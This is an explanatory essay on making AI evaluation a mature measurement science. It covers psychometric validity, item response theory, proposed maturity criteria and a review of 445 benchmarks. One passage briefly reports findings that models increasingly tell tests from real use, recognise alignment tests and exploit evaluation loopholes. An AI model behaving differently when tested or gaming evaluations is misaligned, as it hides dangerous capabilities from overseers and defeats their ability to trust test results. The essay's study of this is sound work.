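# What would make AI evaluation a mature measurement science

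## What is being measured when an AI system is tested?

AI evaluation is the practice of setting tasks for an AI system and drawing conclusions about the system from the results. Most systems tested today are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer requests with text or computer code. Developers cite the results when they release a model, and buyers and policymakers rely on them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks, the most common kind of test, as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Yet many researchers doubt that the results can support these uses. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field still has to mature into a science.

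Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from psychometrics, the discipline that measures psychological attributes such as intelligence. Like people who test AI, psychometricians cannot observe the attribute directly and must infer it from answers. *AI Measurement Science* (2026), a Stanford textbook by Truong and Koyejo, builds its whole account on this point, treating every evaluation as an inference from observed responses to hidden properties.

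### One test from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its new model can reason. It picks 20 problems from past rounds of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Each problem is an item, meaning one question or task. The 20 items and a rule for scoring the answers make up a benchmark. Real benchmarks are usually larger. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* (2026), a chapter of the same textbook, lists MMLU-Pro, with 12,257 multiple-choice questions across 14 fields, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 items, each requiring a fix to a real problem in a software project.

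The laboratory then gives the items to the model through a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings used to run the test. *Lessons from the Trenches* (2024) explains that the developers of one such harness, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, built it after repeatedly struggling to reproduce published results. The harness affects the score, though it is easy to overlook. BigCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks, has one version in which the model completes a piece of code and another in which it follows an instruction in ordinary language. The same model gets different scores on the two versions, even though the items are the same. A harness that also lets the model use tools and work through a task in many steps turns the model into an agent, and is then often called a scaffold. An agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together.

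Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance by improving the prompt, supplying tools or training the model further. With too little effort, they may miss some of the model's abilities. But if they keep adjusting the prompt until the model does well on the test items, the final score partly reflects the adjusting. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, using a handful of items for exploration, typically 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported result. With 20 olympiad problems, that would leave only four to six for the reported result, so we assume that our laboratory tuned on other problems and kept all 20 for the test.

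The model then answers the problems, and a program compares each answer with the key. This comparison can go wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* (2026), another chapter of the textbook, mentions a grader that rejected "$7.00" because the key had "7". When no single answer is correct, as with an essay or a proof, the laboratory may use a second language model as the judge. Suppose our model gets 15 of the 20 problems right. The laboratory averages the scores, reports an accuracy of 75%, and announces that the model can reason.

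### From a score to a capability

At least three claims lie between 15 correct answers and that announcement, and each needs evidence that was not required for the one before.

The narrowest claim is about performance on these 20 problems alone. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. The only statistical uncertainty in this claim is whether the model would answer the problems the same way on another run.

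A broader claim, which NIST calls generalized accuracy, is that the model would also solve about 75% of similar problems. This claim treats the 20 problems as a sample from a larger population, and chance can greatly affect the score on such a small sample. A standard estimate of the error divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. For 15 correct answers out of 20, that gives about 10 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%. If a rival model solved 12 of the same problems, it did worse on this benchmark, but 20 items are too few to show that it would do worse on the next hundred. The calculation also assumes that the sample represents the population. If the laboratory picked its problems by hand, perhaps because they were easy to grade, no formula will correct for any bias this introduced.

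The broadest claim is that the model has a capability, in this case reasoning. Reasoning is a construct, a property that testers infer from answers because they cannot observe it directly. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast constructs with criteria, which testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. They consider it reasonable to infer from a good olympiad score that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. This may be a larger step than they allow, since the contest is for school students and seldom tests linear algebra directly. Concluding that the model has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert needs far more support, because human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and the monitoring of one's own thinking, and olympiad problems provide little evidence about any of these.

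According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, for example by treating a good score on a mathematics benchmark as a general ability to reason mathematically.

A model can also do badly on a test of an ability it has. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) draws on the distinction in linguistics and psychology between performance, what someone does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. A model can score well on a grammar test through shallow shortcuts, but it can also have a better grasp of grammar than its score suggests. Asking a model outright whether a sentence is grammatical can give a different result from checking which sentences it treats as more probable, so a wrong answer may be due more to the question format than to the model.

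The 75% can still be useful. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a test may support a more modest claim even when it cannot support one about reasoning.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when testers repeat it under equivalent conditions. A language model can give different answers to the same question because its output normally involves some randomness. Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider's servers group requests together.

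An average score can hide differences in how consistently models answer individual questions. NIST looked at two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", the models answer word problems about small tables of data, and in "Formal Fallacies", they judge whether an argument is logically valid. The models' results on any single penguin question were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next, but they were less consistent on any single fallacy question.

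(Engineers use the word differently. For them a reliable system is one that performs as required without failure, and researchers at Princeton quote that definition in their comments on NIST's draft guidance for benchmark tests. Here, reliability is a property of the test.)

A reliable test can still be wrong. If an AI judge compares two answers and favors whichever comes first, its scores will be consistent across repeated runs despite the bias. Truong and Koyejo use this kind of bias to show why an analysis of reliability alone can miss a systematic error.

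To catch it, testers have to ask about validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores. Validity is a property of the interpretation more than of the benchmark. Our olympiad test might be a valid measure of skill at contest mathematics but not of reasoning in general. Salaudeen and colleagues sort the questions testers should ask into several kinds, and the table gives the main ones with examples from AI.

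| Kind of validity | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the items cover the whole subject? | A reasoning test with only olympiad problems leaves out everyday common sense. |
| Predictive validity | Does the score forecast an outcome that matters outside the test? | Models with higher coding scores should go on to fix more faults for the companies that use them. |
| Concurrent validity | Does the score agree with an accepted test under the same conditions? | A quick coding test should rank models much as a longer, validated test does. |
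| Construct validity | Does the evidence support reading the score as a measure of the named construct? | A high olympiad score should come from reasoning and not from memory of published solutions. |
| Convergent validity | Do tests of the same construct correlate strongly? | Two reasoning tests by different teams should put models in a similar order. |
| Discriminant validity | Do tests of different constructs correlate less strongly? | A reasoning test should track other reasoning tests more closely than it tracks a quiz on historical dates. |
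| External validity | Does the result hold in other settings? | A model that solves neatly typed problems should also solve them in the words of a confused student. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use and act on the test? | Developers who chase olympiad scores may neglect other kinds of reasoning. |

Predictive and concurrent validity are forms of criterion validity, which compares a score with an outside standard. Convergent and discriminant validity are two kinds of evidence about a construct.

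Construct validity causes the most trouble in AI evaluation, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two ways a test can lack it. The test may leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), as when a "reasoning" test includes only factual questions. Or something unrelated to the construct may affect the scores (construct irrelevance), as when a model loses marks for putting a correct answer in the wrong format.

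The underlying disagreement is about whether "reasoning" has to be a real thing inside the model before anyone can measure it. Truong and Koyejo hold that the construct must exist and must cause the answers. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends a less committal view, in which a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a theory of how it relates to other capabilities and to test results. On this view, researchers can check those relations without first settling whether reasoning exists in a machine. Both views require much more evidence than a single score.

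### Putting ability on a scale

Early thermometers also disagreed with one another. Weidinger and colleagues recall that these disagreements led makers to use more dependable liquids, and that calibration then improved the understanding of temperature itself. Today, we can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, whose temperature is known, or by comparing it with an instrument that works on a different principle. Reasoning benchmarks have no known reference point like melting ice.

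A test score also depends on which items are in the test. A score of 75% on hard problems is better than 75% on easy ones, but plain accuracy treats every item alike, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out. The standard way to handle this in psychometrics is item response theory (IRT). Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe it as a family of statistical models that use hidden factors to explain people's answers. In AI evaluation, language models take the place of the people.

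The simplest member of the family is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model. Every system has an ability, every item has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a system's ability equals the item's difficulty, the gap is 0, exp(0) is 1, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. When the ability is one unit above the difficulty, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. The chance is 88% at two units above and 27% at one unit below. It approaches 100% as ability rises but never reaches it.

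Nobody knows the abilities in advance, so testers estimate them from the answers. They start with a table that has a row for each system and a column for each item, and find the abilities and difficulties that make its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Once the difficulties are known, a new model's ability is easy to find. *ZPD Detector* (2026), which uses the method to choose training data, adjusts the ability until the number of correct answers the formula predicts matches the number the model got.

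Suppose a model attempts three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and gets two right. At an ability of 0.80, its chances of answering them correctly are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to almost exactly two correct answers, so its estimated ability is 0.80. If another model gets two right out of three items with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, its estimated ability is 2.80. Both models have an accuracy of 67%, but their estimated abilities differ by two units.

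In the Rasch model, given the item difficulties, the number of correct answers contains all the information the data hold about a system's ability, so it makes no difference which items the system got right. This is a strong assumption, and anyone who ranks systems by average score in effect relies on it. The two-parameter model relaxes it by also giving each item a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. A correct answer to a more discriminating item counts for more.

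An ability of 0.80 means nothing on its own, because adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the gaps between them, and so every prediction, unchanged. The size of the unit is also a choice, since multiplying all the values by ten and dividing the gap by ten in the formula would give the same predictions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that an ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to fix both by convention. A model with an ability of 2 is not twice as able as a model with an ability of 1, just as a 20°C day is not twice as hot as a 10°C day. If the Rasch model fits, though, differences in ability are meaningful, because a one-unit increase always multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

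Testers must use data to check whether the formula fits. If a model beats its rival on mathematics but loses to it on programming, a single ability score will misdescribe it. The formula also fails if an item is easier for one family of models than for another of equal ability, which is called differential item functioning. Testers can ask a language model the same question a hundred times and get independent answers if it keeps no memory between requests, whereas a person would remember the question. They can therefore estimate the model's chance of success on each item directly and compare it with the formula's prediction.

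Even if a benchmark's scores fit a single scale perfectly, the fit would not show which ability the scale measures. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark whose items come from the public web, where the scale may measure how much of the web each model has memorized.

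## What would a mature science of AI evaluation look like, and who has asked for one?

A benchmark's scores can fit a single scale and still measure the wrong thing, so a mature science of evaluation needs more than a good statistical model. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers, testing organizations and governments published several accounts of what else it needs. The earliest was a modest request about how researchers report results, and later ones covered standards, monitoring after release and official testing bodies.

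### Reporting more than an average

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a 2023 policy article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues objected to summing up a system in one average. A system that classified faces as male or female was right 90% of the time, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The average also depends on the mix of test items. If the testers had used only light-skinned faces, accuracy would have risen sharply with no change in the system.

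The article asks researchers to break results down by the features of a problem that affect performance, and to build benchmarks that test specific capabilities and vary those features systematically. It also asks them to publish the result on every item and to describe each item well enough for others to run their own analyses. Outsiders could then catch a system that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons, such as an image classifier that seemed to recognize ships and horses but relied on backgrounds and watermarks.

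Burnell and colleagues reported that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues gave their evaluation results in full. That figure comes from a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo, so it may not describe the field in 2023. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that their proposal has a statistical drawback, because the more finely researchers slice their data, the more likely some slice is to look bad by chance. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* later repeated the demand for item-level results. The paper introduces an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items to show that researchers can release such data.

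Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the *Science* article, acknowledges in the Santa Fe Institute's *Rethinking how we report AI research* that these changes are only a start. Companies do much of the AI development, and new academic publishing practices do little to constrain them. She suggests that AI products might next go through regulatory approval, as medical products do.

### "Ready for law"

Approval of that kind would need tests that can withstand a legal challenge. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) starts from this problem. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior, imagined a company that loses a lot of money because of a decision not to release a model and challenges the decision in court. Apollo thought existing tests could not yet withstand that much scrutiny.

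One reason was that scores depended too much on details. Apollo cited work by Sclar and colleagues, who found that small changes in a prompt's format could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Another reason was that a low score might only mean the testers had not found the right technique. When Google released Gemini Ultra, the model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with a new way of combining the model's answers. When testers instead sampled 32 answers per question from each model and took the most common one, GPT-4 scored higher.

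Apollo describes three stages in the growth of a field and compares each with a period in aviation. In a nascent field, people are still defining basic terms and trying out procedures. Aviation was at this stage in the early twentieth century, when its pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably. During maturation, which Apollo dates in aviation from about 1920 to 1950, companies, auditors, academics and policymakers agree informally on good practice, but the agreement is too loose to support comprehensive laws. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence. Aviation reached this stage after about 1960, when statistical analysis began to back its safety standards and regulators enforced more detailed rules.

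Apollo calls a mature field "ready for law", meaning that experts widely agree on how to run the tests and that the consequences of each result are clear. But its comparison with aviation suggests that some law can come earlier. The US passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, more than thirty years before aviation reached the stage Apollo calls mature, so limited regulation may help a field mature.

According to Apollo, a mature field should be able to answer questions such as these:

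1. What exactly does the test measure, and do experts agree that this is a good way to measure it?
2. How much of the range of possible inputs does the test cover? A test with one prompt and no rewordings covers very little.
3. Do the results hold under other conditions and in other contexts?
4. How can testers get the same results more consistently when they repeat the test?
5. Can testers give a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 in normal use?
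6. How accurately do results on current systems predict the behavior of future ones?

The guarantee would be especially demanding because testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a single bad outcome to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no bad outcomes in *n* trials would be 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials. The trials would also have to be a fair sample of normal use, which is hard to describe before a product has users.

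Apollo presented its post as a call to action and did not claim to know how to answer these questions. It suggested some research, such as measuring how much computing power testers need to bring out a dangerous behavior. Testers could then compare models by how hard the behavior is to bring out.

### Lessons from cars, planes and medicines

In March 2025, Weidinger and colleagues described what AI evaluation would need to count as a science. Scientists have theories that they can state as testable hypotheses. Their instruments give consistent results that generalize beyond the experiment, and they refine those instruments over time. AI researchers, by contrast, produce static benchmarks quickly and expect them to be much less useful within months.

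The paper uses transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals as better models for AI evaluation, and the first lesson it draws from them is that tests should track real-world performance. Drug companies test a medicine in stages before release, and doctors and manufacturers then report side effects to a public database. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. AI developers have done much less to study how people use their systems. Weidinger and colleagues cite Rauh and colleagues' finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people and the system interact.

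Testers should also keep refining what they measure. The car industry at first blamed accidents on drivers and responded with driver education, licenses and laws against drunk driving. As accidents continued to rise, attention moved to seatbelts and car design, and "crashworthiness" became something to measure. European rules later extended it to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, if monitoring showed that AI-written code works but that users often misunderstand it, AI testers could start to measure how easy the code is to read.

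Good evaluation also needs institutions to fund and enforce it. In the United States, Harvey Wiley's team of government chemists spent several years testing how chemicals in food affected volunteers known as the "Poison Squad". Weidinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could have done this without a central agency. They also cite an estimate that 613,501 lives were saved on American roads between 1960 and 2012, but the count begins six years before the law that introduced federal vehicle safety standards, so the regulator cannot have been responsible for all of them. AI evaluation is becoming expensive too. Running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips.

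These comparisons have limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. A car has a fairly narrow purpose, whereas developers deliberately leave a chatbot's uses open, so it is harder to say what a test should cover. A chatbot can also give different outputs for the same input, and a user's relationship with it can change over months. Since nobody can test every use, Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with high-risk ones such as medicine and law.

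### Governments and a textbook

Governments soon began using the language of measurement. In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are nine countries and the European Union.

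In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight areas of agreement within the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They include clear objectives, methods that others can repeat, estimates of uncertainty, and attention to different languages and cultures. In July, the Network turned part of this list into detailed guidance. It recommends that evaluators state why they are testing, define the construct in advance, and explain why the test measures it. If a program grades the answers, it recommends checking the grades against human judgments on a representative sample.

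The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and leaves out tests of agents and studies of how much AI helps people with a task. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, which is a large gap because validity depends on how people interpret a score.

In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST post available by January 2026, Keller, Steed and Bergman list open problems in AI evaluation. They complain that many evaluations lack a precise account of what was measured. Their open questions include how well tests before release predict what happens afterward, and which human baselines would make a score meaningful.

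*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The report does not recommend policies, but its warning implies another criterion, that a model should behave in a test as it would outside it. Apollo wrote its six questions before this problem became as pressing, and they do not mention it directly. Apollo did report in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognized when it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

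Truong and Koyejo, whose textbook treats evaluation as inference about hidden properties, also warn that quite different sets of hidden abilities can produce the same pattern of answers. Evaluators therefore cannot establish validity from the answers alone and have to build a case from several kinds of evidence. The textbook defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the systems. The problems it leaves open include how to evaluate agents and how to handle abilities that change over time.

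The table below compares these criteria. Several sources state a goal but not what would prove it had been met, so parts of the last column are interpretation.

| Source | Date | What must be shown | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | April 2023 | Where a system succeeds and where it fails | Breakdowns by type of problem, with results for every item |
| Apollo Research | January 2024 | Agreed concepts, wide coverage, robust and repeatable results, statistical guarantees, and predictions about future systems | Stable scores across reruns and rewordings, upper limits on failure rates, and forecasts that later models confirm |
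| Weidinger and colleagues | March 2025 | Testable theories, and reliable instruments that generalize and improve | Successful tests of hypotheses, and agreement between early tests and later monitoring |
| Keller and colleagues | By January 2026 | Valid measurements with known uncertainty | Error estimates, relevant baselines, and comparisons with outcomes in the field |
| UK AISI | February 2026 | Clear objectives and results that others can reproduce | Published methods, successful replications, and tests under realistic conditions |
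| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Detection of dangerous capabilities before release (implied) | The same behavior in tests and in real use, with no gain from loopholes |
| Truong and Koyejo | June 2026 | A score that reflects the hidden property it claims to measure | Several kinds of validity evidence, and variation that comes mainly from real differences between systems |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | July 2026 | A defined construct and fair comparisons | A written rationale for the test, the same grading for every model, and checks against human graders |

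The sources agree on much, but they are not independent of one another. Koyejo co-wrote both the textbook and the paper by Weidinger and colleagues. NIST notes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the Network's consensus reflects many of its own efforts. The criteria also lack thresholds. Apollo's 1 in 10,000 is only an example, and no other source sets a general standard for how reliable a test must be or how well it must predict.

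### What should come first?

Evaluators do not have the time or money to pursue every criterion at once, and they disagree about where to start.

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026), from Humane Intelligence, argues that many evaluators skip the first step of the scientific method, which is to define the concept they are testing. If they settle on a definition only afterward, or never write one down, nobody can check their claims. Common targets are hard to define because they are abstract and people dispute their meaning, as Wallach and colleagues have argued. Weidinger and colleagues suggest breaking such targets into parts. For "misinformation", testers can check whether a model's statements are accurate, but they need studies with people to learn whether anyone believes the statements, and they need to examine the wider system to learn how the statements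 spread.

Others would begin with statistics, which evaluators can apply to the benchmarks they already have. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, argue that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model, because hidden assumptions and poor estimates of uncertainty can make results impossible to interpret. Statistical models can also help evaluators examine concepts such as difficulty. NIST estimated the difficulty of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, from the answers of 22 language models. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels. Either people and models find different questions hard, or the labels were poor, and evaluators can't tell which from the scores alone.

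*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a general theory of measurement to give the field common standards. It likens the field to a "wild-west" in which researchers cannot properly compare their results. The theory would draw on metrology, the science of measurement, and on mathematical work about when numbers can represent the things people measure. Burnell and colleagues need a theory about capabilities instead. To break down a score usefully, researchers must know which features of a problem make it hard for a system, and finding these may take theoretical as well as experimental work.

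Weidinger and colleagues give more weight to real-world relevance because companies already use these systems in medicine, law and education. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) also focuses on real-world impact and outcomes. But results from tests that closely fit one setting are harder to compare. If a bank and a hospital each test a model on their own work, the difference between the scores may come from the work rather than the model. How much similarity a valid comparison requires is an open research question, according to *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026).

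The case for institutions is that good methods have little effect unless someone can apply them and others trust the results. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI site, calls for qualified examiners and for common standards that still allow for local languages and uses. It predicts that common standards will lower costs for companies that operate in several countries. But examiners need agreed methods, and when the Network's members met people from the AI industry in San Diego in December 2025, participants did not even agree on how flexible a reporting template should be. An institution that standardizes too early could enforce weak tests.

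The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they drove progress despite their faults (*He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, recommends setting priorities by first asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. It then recommends running light tests to see whether a deeper study is worthwhile. The right starting point therefore depends on the decision. A company that wants a model to sort customer emails can try several models on a sample of its own emails and report the error, without a theory of intelligence. A government that wants to know whether a model could help design a new weapon has no such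 sample, so it has to work out which abilities matter before it can choose a test.

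## Do benchmarks define what they claim to measure?

Evaluators have to define each ability before they can decide which ones matter. A definition also keeps a construct stable. If a laboratory's "reasoning" test checks final answers one year and written proofs the next, the scores can change even if the model has not. Definitions may still change, as the definition of crashworthiness did, but anyone comparing old and new scores needs to know about the change.

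### From an idea to a score

Political scientists have long faced this problem because they measure things like democracy and ideology, whose meaning people dispute. In 2001, Robert Adcock and David Collier divided measurement into four levels. Wallach, Desai and colleagues applied these levels to AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) and gave a fuller account in *Position* (2025).

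If the laboratory with the 20 olympiad problems wants to measure mathematical reasoning, it starts with a background concept, which includes everything people mean by "mathematical reasoning". Some people mean solving set problems, and others mean proving theorems or contributing to research.

The laboratory then narrows this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the idea to things people can observe. It might define mathematical reasoning as giving a valid argument for an unfamiliar school-level problem. It also has to choose indicators (the features to look for) and say how they combine. The indicators could be whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the final answer is right. A solution would count only if it passed both.

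The laboratory waits until this point to build its measurement instruments, which are the procedures and materials that produce the scores. It writes instructions for graders, trains them and decides how to combine their marks. The graders then mark the model's solutions, which produces the measurements, the fourth level.

Suppose the model gets 15 of the 20 answers right, but the graders find a faulty step in six of those solutions. Under this definition, the model scores 45%. A second laboratory that skipped the definition and only compared answers with a key would report 75%. Both laboratories could call their result a score for mathematical reasoning, and neither would have made a grading error.

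Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a background concept to an instrument without defining what they want to measure. For example, the developers of the mathematics benchmark MATH start from "problem-solving abilities", whereas those of FrontierMath start from what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Good scores on the two may therefore mean different things, although according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, results from tests that both measure mathematical reasoning should converge to some extent. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of such benchmarks usually define part of the concept, for instance by deciding whether to score answers or steps, but they rarely write down a full definition.

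The meaning of a term can vary even within a benchmark. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used tests of whether language models stereotype people. Both rely on crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and give them only a broad definition of a stereotype. Workers may therefore disagree about whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype.

A written definition lets people without technical skills join the argument. In one of the group's examples, evaluators want to count text that demeans social groups, and they define it by patterns such as comparing people to animals or a disease. Disabled people who read the list might object that it leaves out calling them "inspirational". They would have trouble spotting that omission in a text classifier's code. The definition also helps when two tests disagree. If both tests use the same definition, at least one of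 them is probably faulty, but if their definitions differ, they may be measuring different things.

A laboratory can base its definition on an existing theory. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. In this theory, reasoning combines narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, judging a logical argument and planning several steps ahead, and it has known relations to other capabilities such as working memory. Researchers would agree on this structure before writing a test for each task. The theory describes people, though, and abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in a language model. The paper acknowledges that the structure may need to change but argues that starting with the human theory keeps the meaning of "reasoning" close to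 what readers expect.

### Defining the context and the metric

Even with a good definition of reasoning, evaluators still have to choose which problems to use and what number to report. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) expresses measurement tasks in the form "measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*" and argues that evaluators must define all four terms. The instances and the population make up the context, and the amount is the metric.

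One of their examples is a company that wants to know how often its search chatbot stereotypes people. If the company cares about ordinary use, it should sample ordinary queries. A sample from red-teamers, who deliberately try to provoke bad responses, would make stereotyping look much more common than it is in ordinary use. The company also has to decide what counts as stereotyping. The response "Yes, usually" looks harmless on its own, but it endorses a stereotype if the user has just asked whether that stereotype is true.

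The choice of metric can matter as much. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 responses to ordinary queries contain a stereotype. The company could report a rate of 0.2%, or it could report that about 18% of users who send 100 queries will see at least one stereotype, assuming responses are independent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). Both figures are correct, so a company that hasn't chosen a metric in advance can report whichever it prefers.

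Chouldechova and colleagues do not explain how to carry out these steps or which measurements are worth making. One of their own examples also fills in every part of their template without defining what it sets out to evaluate, a tutoring system's mathematical reasoning. They propose to evaluate this by the system's average performance on questions from a Korean university entrance exam, and they list the concept as "performance".

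### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Wallach and colleagues argue from examples, which cannot show how common the problem is. The best evidence on that question comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks.

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" in titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a language model, removed papers that did not fit, such as those about computing speed, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, one reviewer answered a set of questions about the benchmark and another sorted the answers into fixed categories.

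Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 41% of all the papers gave a widely agreed definition, 37% gave a contested one, and 22% gave none.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds the last two groups together and reports that more than half of the benchmarks rest on a contested definition or none. The 22% with no definition are the clearer failure. A paper that states which meaning of "harmlessness" it uses has taken the step that Wallach and colleagues ask for, even if others prefer another meaning, and some concepts may never have a definition that everyone accepts.

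The review also looked at how researchers chose their test items. Only 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items, while 55.2% at least partly used targeted sampling, which means mapping out a range of tasks and choosing items to cover it. 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was easy to get. Convenient data can leave gaps that are hard to see. For example, AIME, a mathematics contest that many evaluators reuse as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how it handles large numbers.

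When comparing results, only 16.0% of researchers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests. To show that their benchmark measured what they said it did, 53.4% offered evidence. The reviewers set a low bar for this evidence, accepting an author's suggestion that a design better captured what users want.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers separately assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect. Judgments such as whether a definition is contested could easily have been different for many papers. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, and everything published after 2024.

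Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and tried them on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K measures up |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Its developers describe both the reasoning and the task, but do not separate logical reasoning from reading comprehension. |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Arithmetic slips can lower the score. The developers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark. |
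| Use a representative set of items | The problem writers worked from varied prompts, and people checked the results. Reworded versions of the questions would help. |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The problems were new, so this does not apply. |
| Prepare for contamination (test items leaking into training data) | It has no reserve of secret problems, and models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind. |
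| Compare models statistically | The sample is large, and the developers report how results vary over several runs. |
| Analyze the errors | The developers did not, though other researchers later did. |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | The developers explain how it improves on older problem sets, but not how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general. |

In their review, Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics. This counts against *The Benchmark Trap*, which infers from the same review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". Without a justification, a test's validity is unproven, but the test may still measure something well. The problem arises when people treat GSM8K scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

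### Can a benchmark do without a construct?

One response is to stop claiming that GSM8K measures reasoning. If a GSM8K score means only that a model can solve problems like those in the benchmark, nobody has to define reasoning.

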